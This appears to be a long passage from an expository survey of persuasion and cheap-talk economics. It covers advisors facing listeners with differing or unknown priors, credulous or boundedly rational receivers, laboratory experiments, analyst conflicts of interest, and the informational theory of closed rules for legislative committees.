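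Alonso and Câmara use the result to explain why industries pay for slanted research. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a tobacco lobbyist and a politician share a prior, and the lobbyist funds either a conclusive study or none. If their priors differ, he will often prefer a study that reveals only part of the truth.

But the advisor expects to gain only because he uses his own prior. If the bureaucrat's prior is correct, her effort still averages 1.7 with the pilot. Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is right, so their theorem predicts how widely advisors will try to persuade but is little help in predicting how often they will succeed.

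### Listening with the wrong prior

A decision-maker who understands the advisor's rule never expects to lose by listening, but someone with a different prior may expect her to. Suppose the judge believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the true share is *g*. If she ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone, she is right with probability 1 − *g*. If she follows his investigation, she is right about every guilty defendant and 4/7 of the innocent ones, so she is right with probability *g* + 4(1 − *g*)/7.

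| True share guilty | Right if she ignores the investigation | Right if she follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 61% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 83% |

A prosecutor who believes that 60 percent of defendants are guilty thinks his evidence doubles the judge's accuracy. An outsider who puts the figure at 10 percent thinks the same evidence greatly reduces it. The judge herself expects to be right 70 percent of the time with or without that evidence.

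The formula for the two posteriors also shows how much evidence would protect her. If she initially overestimates the odds of guilt by a factor *k*, she will still overestimate them by the same factor after any result, so she is right to convict only if her own odds are then at least *k* to 1. If 10 percent of defendants are guilty and she believes 30 percent are, *k* is about 3.9, and she would need to be 79 percent sure. A conclusive investigation always meets this threshold. The prosecutor's investigation leaves her at exactly 50 percent, so even a slight overestimate of guilt makes her worse off than if she had ignored him.

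### What it is worth to know the listener

The advisor can also be wrong about the listener. Suppose the prosecutor and judge again share a prior of 0.3, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt reaches a threshold *t*, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. A prosecutor who knows which judge he faces can design the investigation for her and reach the ceiling *p*/*t*. He wins 0.3/0.4 = 75 percent of cases before the lenient judge and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent before the strict one, for an average of 56 percent.

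If he doesn't know which judge he faces, he has to choose one investigation for both. A result that leaves the probability of guilt at 0.4 convinces only the lenient judge, so it leads to conviction half the time. A result that leaves it at 0.8 always leads to conviction. Since the posteriors must average 0.3, he can produce the first result in at most 75 percent of cases and the second in at most 37.5 percent. Either plan therefore secures a conviction in 37.5 percent of cases (0.75 × 0.5 or 0.375 × 1). Mixing the two doesn't help, because the chance of conviction is 1.25 times the posterior for both results and no higher multiple is possible. His best success rate is therefore 37.5 percent, and knowing the judge would raise it by half.

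The prosecutor gains most from knowing which kind of judge he faces at these odds. If the judge were strict only one time in five, the prosecutor would design his investigation for a lenient judge and win 60 percent of cases, compared with 67.5 percent if he knew the judge's type.

The lenient judge benefits from keeping her threshold secret if the advisor aims for 0.8, because she then gets much stronger evidence than she needs. If he aims for 0.4, she gains nothing, because the evidence only just persuades her. Asking for her threshold and tailoring the investigation to her answer wouldn't help him, since Kolotilin and colleagues found that, for choices between two actions, such tailoring achieves no more than a single public report. He has to learn her threshold some other way, for instance from her past decisions.

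An advisor who doesn't know the listener's prior faces the same difficulty. A judge with a prior of 0.3 who convicts at 0.4 responds to every piece of evidence exactly as a judge with a prior of 0.39 who convicts at 0.5. The strict judge behaves like one with a prior of 0.10 who convicts at 0.5.

### Planning for the worst listener

The prosecutor in the last example could assign probabilities to facing each of the two judges. When he can't, he may look for an investigation that works tolerably well whoever hears the case. The standard investigation doesn't, because if the judge's prior is 0.29 instead of 0.3, an incriminating result raises her belief in the defendant's guilt only to 0.49, and she acquits everybody.

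In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2018), Hu and Weng consider an advisor who shares the listener's original prior but doesn't know what she has learned since. He knows only the range in which her belief now lies, and he judges each investigation by its worst possible outcome. If that range is 0.25 to 0.35, his best choice is to investigate as if her belief were 0.25, incriminating a third of innocent defendants. He then wins 53 percent of cases whatever she has learned. A range of 0.29 to 0.31 lets him guarantee 59 percent. As the range narrows, the guarantee approaches the standard 60 percent, although the standard investigation might win almost nothing. If the original prior is close enough to the top of the range, he does better with an investigation that won't persuade her when her own news is unfavourable to him.

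An advisor who has no idea what the listener has learned should reveal everything. She may already know the truth. In that case he can't change her decision, so no investigation can guarantee him more than the 30 percent he wins by revealing everything.

The prosecutor's problem has only two states, so he can prepare for a single worst belief. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) studies a range of states, where the worst prior depends on the advisor's plan. For example, suppose the platform's products have quality uniform between 0 and 1, and a customer buys only if she expects at least 3/4. If she shares the uniform prior, the platform recommends everything above 1/2 and sells half the time. But if the platform knows only that nine-tenths of her prior is uniform, the remaining tenth could be anywhere. If it is at 1/2, she expects a recommended product to have quality 0.70,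 so she doesn't buy.

The dangerous quality is the one where the shortfall from 3/4, multiplied by the chance of a recommendation, is largest. The platform does best to spread this danger evenly, which means recommending poorer products with probability

*c* / (3/4 − quality).

Balancing sales against the customer's doubts gives a *c* of about 0.093. The platform then always recommends products with a quality above 0.66. Below 0.66, the probability of a recommendation falls along the curve to about a third at 0.48, and the platform never recommends anything below 0.48. It makes a sale 44 percent of the time. If three-tenths of the customer's prior is unknown, the platform sometimes recommends products with a quality as low as 0.41, and it makes a sale 38 percent of the time.

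Kosterina proves that this pattern is general. The less the advisor knows about the decision-maker's prior, the more states he includes in his recommendation and the less often he makes it. He may include even the worst states, so a judge could sometimes convict completely innocent people, which would not happen if the prosecutor knew that the judge shared his prior. The decision-maker still prefers an advisor who is unsure of her prior to one who knows it exactly, but making an unsure advisor more unsure can hurt them both. Kosterina suggests that the results may explain why courts should tell prosecutors little about the judge they will face.

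Judging every plan by its worst case is very cautious, and an advisor usually has some idea of what to expect. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) assumes he has a best guess that he doesn't fully trust. He first finds all the policies that do as well as possible in the worst case, where other sources may also inform his listeners and the listeners respond in the way that suits him least. He then uses his guess to choose among those policies.

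In the prosecutor's case, the first step alone determines the choice. Further evidence can undo the effect of his standard investigation, as the defence lawyer's rival investigation did, so only a conclusive investigation guarantees his 30 convictions. With more states, several policies may pass the first step, and Dworczak and Pavan identify when caution requires the advisor to let the listener tell certain states apart.

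Past behaviour can also narrow the range of priors the listener might hold. In Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the advisor sees how a population with the listener's preferences has acted, but not what information those people had. He then plans for the worst prior that could explain their actions. Suppose judges who convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 have convicted 60 percent of defendants. That probability was at least 0.5 in the cases they convicted and at most 0.5 in the others, so their prior must lie between 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Knowing only how often they convicted, the prosecutor can design an investigation for a prior of 0.3, which persuades at every prior in that range and guarantees him a conviction rate of at least 60 percent.

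### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

So far the advisor has obtained his evidence without effort. If he has to work for it, a decision-maker may want an advisor who disagrees with her. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the two have the same preferences in every state but different prior beliefs about which states are likely. The advisor's effort determines his chance of finding evidence, which he can withhold but not falsify.

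Suppose she thinks the state averages 0 and he thinks it averages μ. Both give it a variance of 1, and the evidence measures it with an error that also has a variance of 1. On seeing the evidence, each moves halfway from their own prior towards it. With squared-error losses, and evidence that both of them see, he gains from a successful investigation by

1/2 + [μ² − (μ/2)²].

The 1/2 comes from reducing his uncertainty about the state, and a like-minded adviser would gain that much too. The term in brackets comes from persuasion. Without evidence she chooses 0, which he thinks is wrong by μ. He expects evidence to move her choice halfway to μ and to leave his own estimate at μ on average, so their disagreement halves. At μ = 1 he gains 1.25 from finding evidence, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser, so he works harder to find it.

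An adviser with the same prior who simply wants an action higher by 1 has no such motive. He knows that evidence won't shift her action on average, so he gains only 0.5. If he also holds the different opinion, and it points the same way as his bias, his gain rises to 2.25. Che and Kartik call this adviser a zealot. If his bias runs against his opinion, his gain falls to 0.25, and they call him a sceptic.

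When only the adviser sees the evidence, he hides some of the evidence against his opinion. The listener knows this, so she leans away from his opinion whenever he reports finding nothing, as the minister did with a toxicologist who might have no records. Her reaction gives him another reason to look for evidence he can show. If his effort were fixed, she would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing. Because his effort can change, Che and Kartik prove that she does better with one who disagrees at least slightly. A small disagreement leads him to hide very little, while the extra effort it produces is large by comparison.

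This advantage disappears if she lets him make the decision, because he then has nobody to persuade. It also depends on whether he really holds a different opinion, so a like-minded colleague told to play devil's advocate would not have the same motive.

### Evidence that a worldview rules out

All of this assumes that the listener gives every state some probability. If her prior for a state is zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero after any evidence she thought possible. If she sees something she thought impossible, the rule is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019) studies advisors whose listeners have such gaps in their worldview. The title of an earlier version, *Hide or Surprise?* (2015), refers to the advisor's choice between concealing what he knows and confronting his audience with something it didn't expect.

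For example, suppose the minister is sure that a river's contamination is either natural or comes from the factory. It has never occurred to her that it might come from an abandoned mine, and all three sources are actually equally likely. A biologist who wants the factory closed can commit to a test that shows only whether the contamination is natural. Whenever it is not, the minister is certain that the factory is to blame and closes it. This happens two-thirds of the time, and she is wrong in half of those cases. The factory's toxicologist would prefer to show her a metal that could only have come from the mine.

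If the advisor reveals evidence that contradicts the listener's worldview, she has to adopt a new one, and her old prior doesn't determine which. People are often reluctant to make such a change. Galperti works out when the advisor still does best by changing her worldview, and when he does better by concealing the evidence and exploiting the worldview she already has.

An advisor may also change how the listener interprets facts she already knows. In *Using Models to Persuade*, persuaders offer explanations of past data, and listeners prefer the explanation that makes the data more likely. This limits persuasion because, by Bayes' rule, the listener's posterior for a state can be no higher than her prior divided by the probability of the data under the explanation. To take the judge from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor must offer an explanation that gives the data a probability of at most 0.6.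 If the judge already has an explanation that makes the data more likely than that, she will keep it and acquit. But if the true explanation gives the data a probability of only 0.1, the prosecutor can make her certain of guilt with a false one that gives them a probability of 0.3.

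## Credulous decision-makers and limited strategic reasoning

Suppose the minister in the running example no longer allows for the toxicologist's bias, but believes him and sets whatever limit he reports. He then reports the true θ plus 0.1 and gets exactly the limit he wants. Her expected loss is *b*², or 0.01, about a third of a rational minister's expected loss of 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

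The credulous minister does better because the toxicologist has no reason to be vague with her. He reports everything he knows plus a fixed error, and the limit is the same as if she had let him set it.

Belief beats equilibrium talk at every bias small enough for cheap talk to work. With two intervals, the rational minister's loss is 1/48 + *b*², which always exceeds *b*², and with more intervals the bias costs her even more. Once cheap talk fails, she ignores him and loses 1/12. The credulous minister's loss reaches that level when *b* is √(1/12), or about 0.29. Beyond that point, the rational minister still loses 0.083, while the credulous one's loss grows without limit. (If he cannot claim more than 1, her loss is *b*² − 2*b*³/3, the crossing point moves to 0.33, and she never loses more than 1/3.)

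A rational minister can't get this benefit by deciding to believe him, because she would want to subtract 0.1 once she heard his figure. The benefit also depends on him knowing that she is credulous. If he expects her to subtract 0.1, he adds 0.2, and a minister who believes him loses 0.04.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Models of *level-k reasoning* assume that people think a fixed number of steps about each other, starting from a naive player:

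| Level | Advisor claims | Decision-maker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ | the claim |
| 1 | θ + *b* | the claim minus *b* |
| 2 | θ + 2*b* | the claim minus 2*b* |

Each decision-maker responds correctly to an advisor at her own level, and each advisor responds correctly to a decision-maker one level below him. As long as the claims stay within the scale, a decision-maker at level *k* who meets an advisor at level *j* chooses θ + (*j* − *k*)*b* and loses (*j* − *k*)²*b*².

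Advice can reveal more information under limited reasoning than in equilibrium, because at any one level of reasoning each claim corresponds to a single state. Mixing levels may lose little of this information. Suppose half of toxicologists add 0.1 to the true value and the other half add 0.2. A minister who knows this but can't tell them apart should subtract 0.15, which leaves a squared error of only 0.0025.

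Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) studies lies about intentions, starting from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and attack Normandy on D-Day. In a simpler case, an attacker announces one of two beaches, attacks either, and wins if the defending commander is at the beach not attacked. The result depends on how many commanders believe the announcement. If all commanders were rational, the announcement would mean nothing and the attacker would win half the time.

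Suppose 40 percent of commanders believe the attacker's announcement. If the rational ones guard the other beach five times in six, each beach is defended half the time. The attacker then gains nothing by lying, so the rational commanders protect the credulous ones. But if 60 percent believe him, too few rational commanders remain to guard the other beach half the time. He always attacks the beach he did not name. The rational commanders all guard it, so he wins only against the credulous ones, which is 60 percent of the time. Crawford likewise finds equilibria in which rational players exploit the others but are not fooled.

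### When the advisor does not know how credulous she is

Suppose the toxicologist thinks the minister is credulous with probability *n* and otherwise rational. As in Kartik's model of lying costs, a rational minister works back from his claim ρ to the state, so imitating a slightly higher state moves her limit towards the one he wants. But a credulous minister already sets the limit too high for him, by ρ − θ − *b*, and a higher claim makes this worse. The two effects balance when

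(1 − *n*)*b* = *n*(ρ − θ − *b*)ρ′,

where ρ′ is again the rate at which claims rise with the state. In the lowest state he exaggerates by *b*, and in higher states the exaggeration rises towards *b*/*n*. The risk of overshooting with a credulous minister takes the place of the lying cost, and the highest states again share the top claim. With *b* = 0.1, the results are:

| Chance that she is credulous | Rational minister learns θ exactly below | Loss if she is rational | Loss if she is credulous |
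|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere | 0.031 | – |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.009 |

A rational minister benefits if the toxicologist thinks she might be credulous, but a credulous minister is worse off if he thinks she is probably rational. If he puts the chance that she is credulous at 25 percent, a credulous minister would do better to ignore him, which would give her a loss of 0.083.

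Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani analysed credulous audiences in 2006 and extended this work with Navin Kartik in 2007. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, explain that the later model has no highest state, so rational listeners can work out the truth in every state, while naive ones are deceived. Ying Chen's 2011 model adds advisors who always tell the truth. In this model, a rational listener may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action, because strategic advisors favour the boldest claims.

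### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006) tested cheap talk in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and chose any set of them. The receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set, then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, messages conveyed less as the sender's bias grew. But in what experimenters call *overcommunication*, senders consistently revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicts.

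Blume, Lai and Lim report that Cai and Wang assigned a subject to a type if more than 60 percent of the subject's choices fit it, and that 75 percent of subjects could be classified this way. Few were at level 0. Most senders were at level 1 or 2, while most receivers were either at level 2 or chose the best response to senders' actual behavior. Average earnings were still close to the equilibrium prediction. Cai and Wang attribute the overcommunication to the less sophisticated players, who in their view met each other too rarely to earn much from it.

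Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, used a simpler game in which states, messages and actions were all whole numbers from 1 to 5. The receiver wanted to match the state, and the sender wanted a number higher by 0, 1 or 2. In the main experiment, 36 Caltech students played 45 rounds with changing partners:

| Bias | Correlation of state and action: predicted | Observed | Receiver's average points: predicted | Observed |
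|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 110.0 | 101.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

At a bias of 2, receivers' actions followed the state, although theory predicts no communication. The receivers still earned no more than they would have by ignoring every message and choosing 3. Given how senders behaved, the best response was to choose 3 after a message of "5" and 2 after any lower one, so the information could not have helped receivers much. At a bias of 1, actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium, so overcommunication does not mean that receivers always use advice better than theory predicts.

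Wang and colleagues also tracked the senders' eyes. Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true state as at those for each of the other states, which suggests that they had trouble taking the viewpoint of a receiver who did not know the true state. Senders whose messages fitted level 1 looked mostly at the payoffs from the true number and from the number they wanted, while those at level 2 often looked one step further.

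Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Guilt does not seem to be the whole explanation, because at a bias of 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told larger lies (0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for the others).

At a bias of 2, a statistical model that combined senders' messages with where they looked was wrong about the state 38 percent of the time, while receivers were wrong 78 percent of the time. Using the model's predictions would have raised receivers' earnings from 81 points to 98. Senders didn't know that anyone would use their gaze this way, and might have looked elsewhere if they had.

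Senders may tell the truth because they dislike lying or because they expect honesty to serve their interests. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, separated these motives by combining team decisions with strategic and non-strategic communication. In the strategic setting, the vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to the senders' own beliefs. An honest sender may therefore expect the receiver to discount his message, or to respond in some other way that makes lying unprofitable.

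How many steps people reason through also seems to depend on the game. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had 118 students in Taiwan play the five-state game and then a three-state version. In the simpler game, the share of senders at level 1 fell from 39 percent to 25 percent, and more senders reached level 2, which matches equilibrium play in that game. The share at level 0 stayed between 12 and 14 percent. Since everyone played the simpler game second, practice may explain part of the change.

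Receivers do not always become less credulous with practice. In a 2001 experiment described by Blume, Lai and Lim, receivers kept following recommendations that revealed the sender was of a type they should not have obeyed. This "sucker behavior" was stable, and one type of sender still got his favourite action every time in the last five of 40 rounds, although no equilibrium allows it. By contrast, Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that with two senders whose motives were private, exaggeration increased over time and communication unravelled. Receivers did well by averaging the two messages, and senders still exaggerated much less than a level-k model predicted.

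### Investors and disclosed conflicts

Wang and colleagues compare their game to the ratings that Merrill Lynch's analysts gave shares during the internet boom, from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell". One of them, Henry Blodget, rated no internet stock 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. He kept one company's rating at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and he disparaged the company in private emails. An investor who understood his habits could have taken a middling rating as advice to sell.

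In a 2007 paper, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar examined trading after analysts' recommendations to see whether investors make this correction. Large traders bought after "strong buy", did not react to "buy" and sold after "hold". They discounted recommendations further when the analyst's firm had underwritten the shares. Small traders bought after both "strong buy" and "buy" and did not react to "hold", as if they took the words literally. These results match the model's mixed audience, though trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading. Small investors may also not find it worth the effort to learn about analysts' incentives.

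Disclosing an advisor's conflict of interest may not be enough to protect the people who receive the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisors who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was accurate and others if it was high, and the experimenters disclosed the second incentive to only some of the estimators. Disclosure led the biased advisors to exaggerate more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

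In the running example, suppose that disclosure leads the toxicologist to add 0.2 instead of 0.1, while a previously credulous minister starts subtracting 0.05. The minister's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.0225. Disclosure harms her because she subtracts less than the extra 0.1 he adds, whereas in an earlier example it harmed the rational minister by making informative talk impossible.

### Judges who misweigh evidence

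A decision-maker may understand the advisor's motives and still make mistakes with probabilities. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) study advisors who can commit to an investigation and know how the decision-maker misinterprets the results. Their method applies when her posterior depends only on the prior and on the posterior that Bayes' rule would have given her. The advisor works out what she would do with her distorted posterior, graphs his resulting payoff against the correct posterior, and takes the graph's concave envelope (the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it), as he would with a Bayesian decision-maker.

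For example, suppose the judge moves only half as far from her prior of 0.3 as she should. The evidence must then justify a probability of guilt of 0.7 before she reaches 0.5. Another judge might neglect the base rate, the share of defendants who are guilty. If she ignores it completely, her posterior odds depend only on how much likelier the result is when the defendant is guilty, so a result that is equally likely either way leaves her at one half. The prosecutor's best investigation gives:

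| How the judge updates | Correct probability at which she convicts | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves half as far as she should | 0.70 | 43% | 87% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| Ignores the prior | 0.30 | 100% | 30% |

The judge who underreacts to evidence does better than a Bayesian judge because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. If the evidence were fixed, underreacting could only hurt her, since she would acquit defendants who were 60 percent likely to be guilty. De Clippel and Zhang find that a customer similarly benefits from being biased against a firm's product when she interprets information about it.

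An advisor would most like to face a decision-maker who adopts any belief he suggests, and least like to face one who never changes her mind. For updating rules between these extremes, de Clippel and Zhang prove that if two different rules in their class have invertible distortions, neither is better for the advisor in every problem.

Their method does not cover people who count the same evidence more than once. Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin showed in 2018 that an advisor facing such a person can get close to his best possible outcome. Suppose ten witnesses all report the result of one test, and the judge treats their reports as independent. Even if the test incriminates every guilty defendant and 92 percent of innocent ones, she convicts whenever the result is incriminating, because she thinks ten weak pieces of evidence add up to strong evidence, and the prosecutor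 wins 94 percent of cases.

A judge may also understand the evidence but make random errors in acting on it. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, assume that she errs less often when the difference in payoff between her two actions is larger. When the probability of guilt is one half, she convicts half the time, so the prosecutor wins only about 30 percent of cases with the standard investigation. If she convicts 85 percent of the time at a probability of 0.68, the prosecutor does better by aiming for about that level, and wins 38 percent.

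Feng and colleagues prove that an advisor whose payoff does not depend on the state should reveal less to a more rational decision-maker. They also show that if the advisor uses the investigation designed for a fully rational decision-maker, he always gets at least half the payoff he could have achieved by knowing how error-prone the actual decision-maker was.

### Supplying an explanation

The decision-maker may also misjudge an explanation of data she already has. In *Using Models to Persuade*, by Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, she prefers the explanation that fits the data better and doesn't ask why the advisor chose it.

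Suppose eight monthly tests of the river came out bad, bad, clean, bad, clean, clean, clean and clean. The minister assumes that the chance of a clean result never changes and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She then expects the next test to be clean with probability 0.6. The toxicologist tells her that a new filter installed after the fourth month made the earlier tests irrelevant. If she accepts this and applies the same reasoning to only the last four tests, the probability rises to 0.83.

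She adopts his explanation because it fits the record much better, giving this exact sequence a chance of 1/100, compared with 1/504 under hers. But he saw the results before choosing when the change occurred. If a change had been equally likely after any of the first seven months, the average chance of the sequence would be 0.0046, only 2.3 times as high as under her explanation. If one plant in ten undergoes such a change over eight months, the probability that this one did is about 20 percent.

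An honest rival who defends the original explanation would not help the minister, because that explanation still fits the record less well. But competition can limit how far her beliefs move. Under the best-fitting explanation, the eight results were bound to happen whatever the plant's condition, so a minister who accepts it learns nothing from them about the next test.

The advisor can also restrict how the listener interprets his messages. De Clippel and Zhang describe a 2019 model by Kfir Eliaz, Ran Spiegler and Heidi Thysen in which the listener can interpret the messages only with a "dictionary" that the advisor provides. By choosing the dictionary, he in effect chooses how she updates her beliefs, and in some cases he can persuade her every time.

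## Legislative committees and delegation to agencies

So far the decision-maker has kept full control of the final decision, but she can also give some of it up. The US House of Representatives does this when it considers a committee's bill under a *closed rule*. Members may not amend the bill, so they must either pass it as it stands or keep the status quo. Under an *open rule*, they may amend it however they like.

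The US House of Representatives began restricting amendments regularly in the late nineteenth century, and since 1883 a simple majority has been enough to adopt a special order that forbids them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would agree to restrict amendments to a committee's bill when the committee wants a different policy. Their answer, known as the *informational theory* of committees, is that the House gets better-informed laws in return.

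### Why giving up amendments can pay

Their model is close to the running example. Let θ be the best policy for the House, and suppose the committee knows θ and wants a policy 0.1 higher. The status quo is 0.5. Under an open rule, the House can rewrite the committee's bill, so the bill is only a message. The committee is in the same position as the toxicologist, and the House's expected loss is 0.031.

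Under a closed rule, the outcome depends on θ:

- If θ is below 0.4 or above 0.8, the committee proposes θ + 0.1 and the House passes it.
- If θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the policy stays at 0.5.
- If θ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the committee proposes 0.9 and the House passes it.

When θ is 0.2, for example, the committee proposes 0.3. The House can infer that θ is 0.2 and would prefer that policy, but it must choose between 0.3 and 0.5, so it accepts 0.3. It rejects any bill between 0.5 and 0.9, because the committee would propose a small increase even when the House would be better off with none. A bill of 0.9 is more believable, because if θ were below 0.6, the committee would want a policy below 0.7 and would rather keep 0.5 than get 0.9. The House therefore infers that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes it just willing to accept.

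For a general bias, the House's expected loss under the closed rule is

*b*² + (16/3)*b*³,

which is 0.015 at *b* = 0.1, half its loss under the open rule. The first term is the cost of a policy that is too high by *b* on average, and the second comes from the imprecise decisions when θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The committee gains even more, as its loss drops from 0.041 to 0.005.

The House has to make its promise before it sees the bill. If members could amend a bill of 0.3 after reading it, they would cut it to 0.2, and a committee that expected this would have asked for more. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House makes the promise more credible by giving procedural powers to the Speaker and the Rules Committee.

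The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to study the subject. Suppose the committee must pay to learn θ, and the House can see whether it has done so. At *b* = 0.1, learning θ is worth 0.053 to the committee under an open rule and 0.088 under a closed one. If the research costs 0.07, the committee does it only under the closed rule, so the House's loss is 0.015 under a closed rule and 0.083 under an open one. Under an open rule, the committee does too little research because it ignores the House's gain, which is as large as its own. Under a closed rule, an extreme committee may do too much, because its expertise lets it move policy in its own direction.

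With the status quo in the middle of the scale, the House prefers the closed rule at any bias up to about 0.16, even if the committee would do the research without it. If the committee is more extreme than this, the House should restrict amendments only when the committee would not otherwise do the research. If the committee is very extreme, the House should never restrict amendments.

Gilligan and Krehbiel connect the rise of restrictive rules to uncertainty at a time when the economy and the work of Congress were changing quickly. Members introduced 37,409 bills between 1871 and 1881, and 81,060 between 1891 and 1901. But the House might also have restricted amendments simply to save time, since it had twice as many bills.

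### Committees with opposed members

In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the theory to a committee with two informed members whose biases are equal and opposite. In the equilibrium they chose for the open rule, the House ignores both members if they disagree and sets the policy at 0.5. This threat keeps them honest only when θ is more than 2*b* away from 0.5. Otherwise, one of them would prefer a policy of 0.5 to a policy of θ, so the House learns only that θ is within 2*b* of 0.5. Its expected loss is (16/3)*b*³, or about 0.005 at *b* = 0.1.

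Under their closed rule, one member proposes a bill and the other comments on it. In their equilibrium, the House's decisions are better informed than under the open rule, but the policy tilts towards the proposer. At a bias of 0.1, the tilt outweighs the better information, and the House prefers the open rule. At 0.2, it prefers the closed rule, under which its loss is 0.019, compared with 0.043 under the open rule.

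Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that this case for the closed rule depends on the choice of equilibrium. When the members are biased in opposite directions, the House can learn θ exactly under an open rule at any bias up to 1/4, if it varies its response to a disagreement based on what each member said. A closed rule always loses some information. When the members are biased in the same direction, every rule loses some information, but the closed rule loses less than the open one. The original argument for restricting amendments therefore still holds for one-sided committees, but it fails for balanced ones if the House can respond to disagreements as Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium requires.

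### A laboratory legislature

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested these predictions with 320 students in Hong Kong. Two senders saw a number between 0 and 100, and a receiver who had not seen it chose the policy. One sender wanted the policy to be 10 or 20 points above the number, and the other wanted it the same distance below. Under the closed rule, the receiver could only accept the first sender's proposal or choose 50. In a third version, only one sender advised the receiver, under an open rule. Each session had 30 rounds, with the groups reshuffled between rounds.

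The receivers' average losses, converted to the scale of the running example, were:

| Rule and senders | Bias | Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | Krishna and Morgan's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two senders | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Open, two senders | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Closed, two senders | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Closed, two senders | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
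| Open, one sender | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Open, one sender | 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.038 |

Under the open rule, doubling the bias more than tripled the loss, although Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium predicts no loss at either bias. Under the closed rule, proposers used their power much as Gilligan and Krehbiel expected. At the lower bias, the policy was the proposer's ideal in 60.5 percent of rounds and the receiver's ideal in 3 percent.

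However, the closed rule did not produce measurably better-informed decisions. Its clearest effect was to move policy closer to what the proposer wanted, so receivers did better under the open rule. That difference was only marginally significant at the lower bias and not significant at the higher one. Each version had only four independent groups of players, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

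Adding an opposed sender also helped much less than either theory predicts, partly because single senders revealed more than they should have in equilibrium, as in other cheap-talk experiments. Pairs of senders also exaggerated heavily in opposite directions, and their recommendations were on average 48 points apart at the lower bias and 75 points apart at the higher one. Battaglini and colleagues find that receivers often reacted by choosing 50, which they call a "confusion effect". At the higher bias, 10.7 percent of policies were within half a point of 50, compared with only 0.5 percent of the true numbers. Some of these choices may not reflect confusion, since 50 is a reasonable response when one sender says 0 and the other says 100.

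The senders were given the number, so the experiment does not test whether a closed rule encourages committees to do research, which was half of the original argument for the rule.

### Rival explanations of committees

Barry Weingast and William Marshall proposed a *distributive* theory in 1988. Legislators want benefits for their own districts and trade votes to get them, but such bargains are fragile. Urban members who support farm subsidies this year cannot be sure that rural members will support housing next year. If each group controls the committee that matters most to it, neither can easily take back what it conceded. On this view, a closed rule protects the bargain whether or not the committee knows more than the House.

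*Legislative Leviathan*, a 1993 book by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, argues that majority party leaders use committee seats to reward loyal members and use their control of the agenda to keep divisive proposals off the floor. This *partisan* theory fits a more recent increase in restrictive rules. Reforms in the 1970s led more members to offer floor amendments, which the minority party could use to delay or obstruct the majority's business.

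The distributive theory implies that committees should be full of *preference outliers*, members who want much more than the typical legislator from the programmes they oversee. Under the informational theory, the House has a reason to avoid such committees, because an extreme committee conveys less information. In 1990, Krehbiel compared interest groups' ratings of committee members with their ratings of the whole House and found few committees that clearly differed from the House. Richard Hall and Bernard Grofman objected that general ratings can miss the relevant differences. A member of the Agriculture Committee may vote like everyone else on most subjects and still want far higher farm subsidies. Other researchers found more outliers using different statistical methods, and Battaglini and colleagues describe the field evidence as conflicting.

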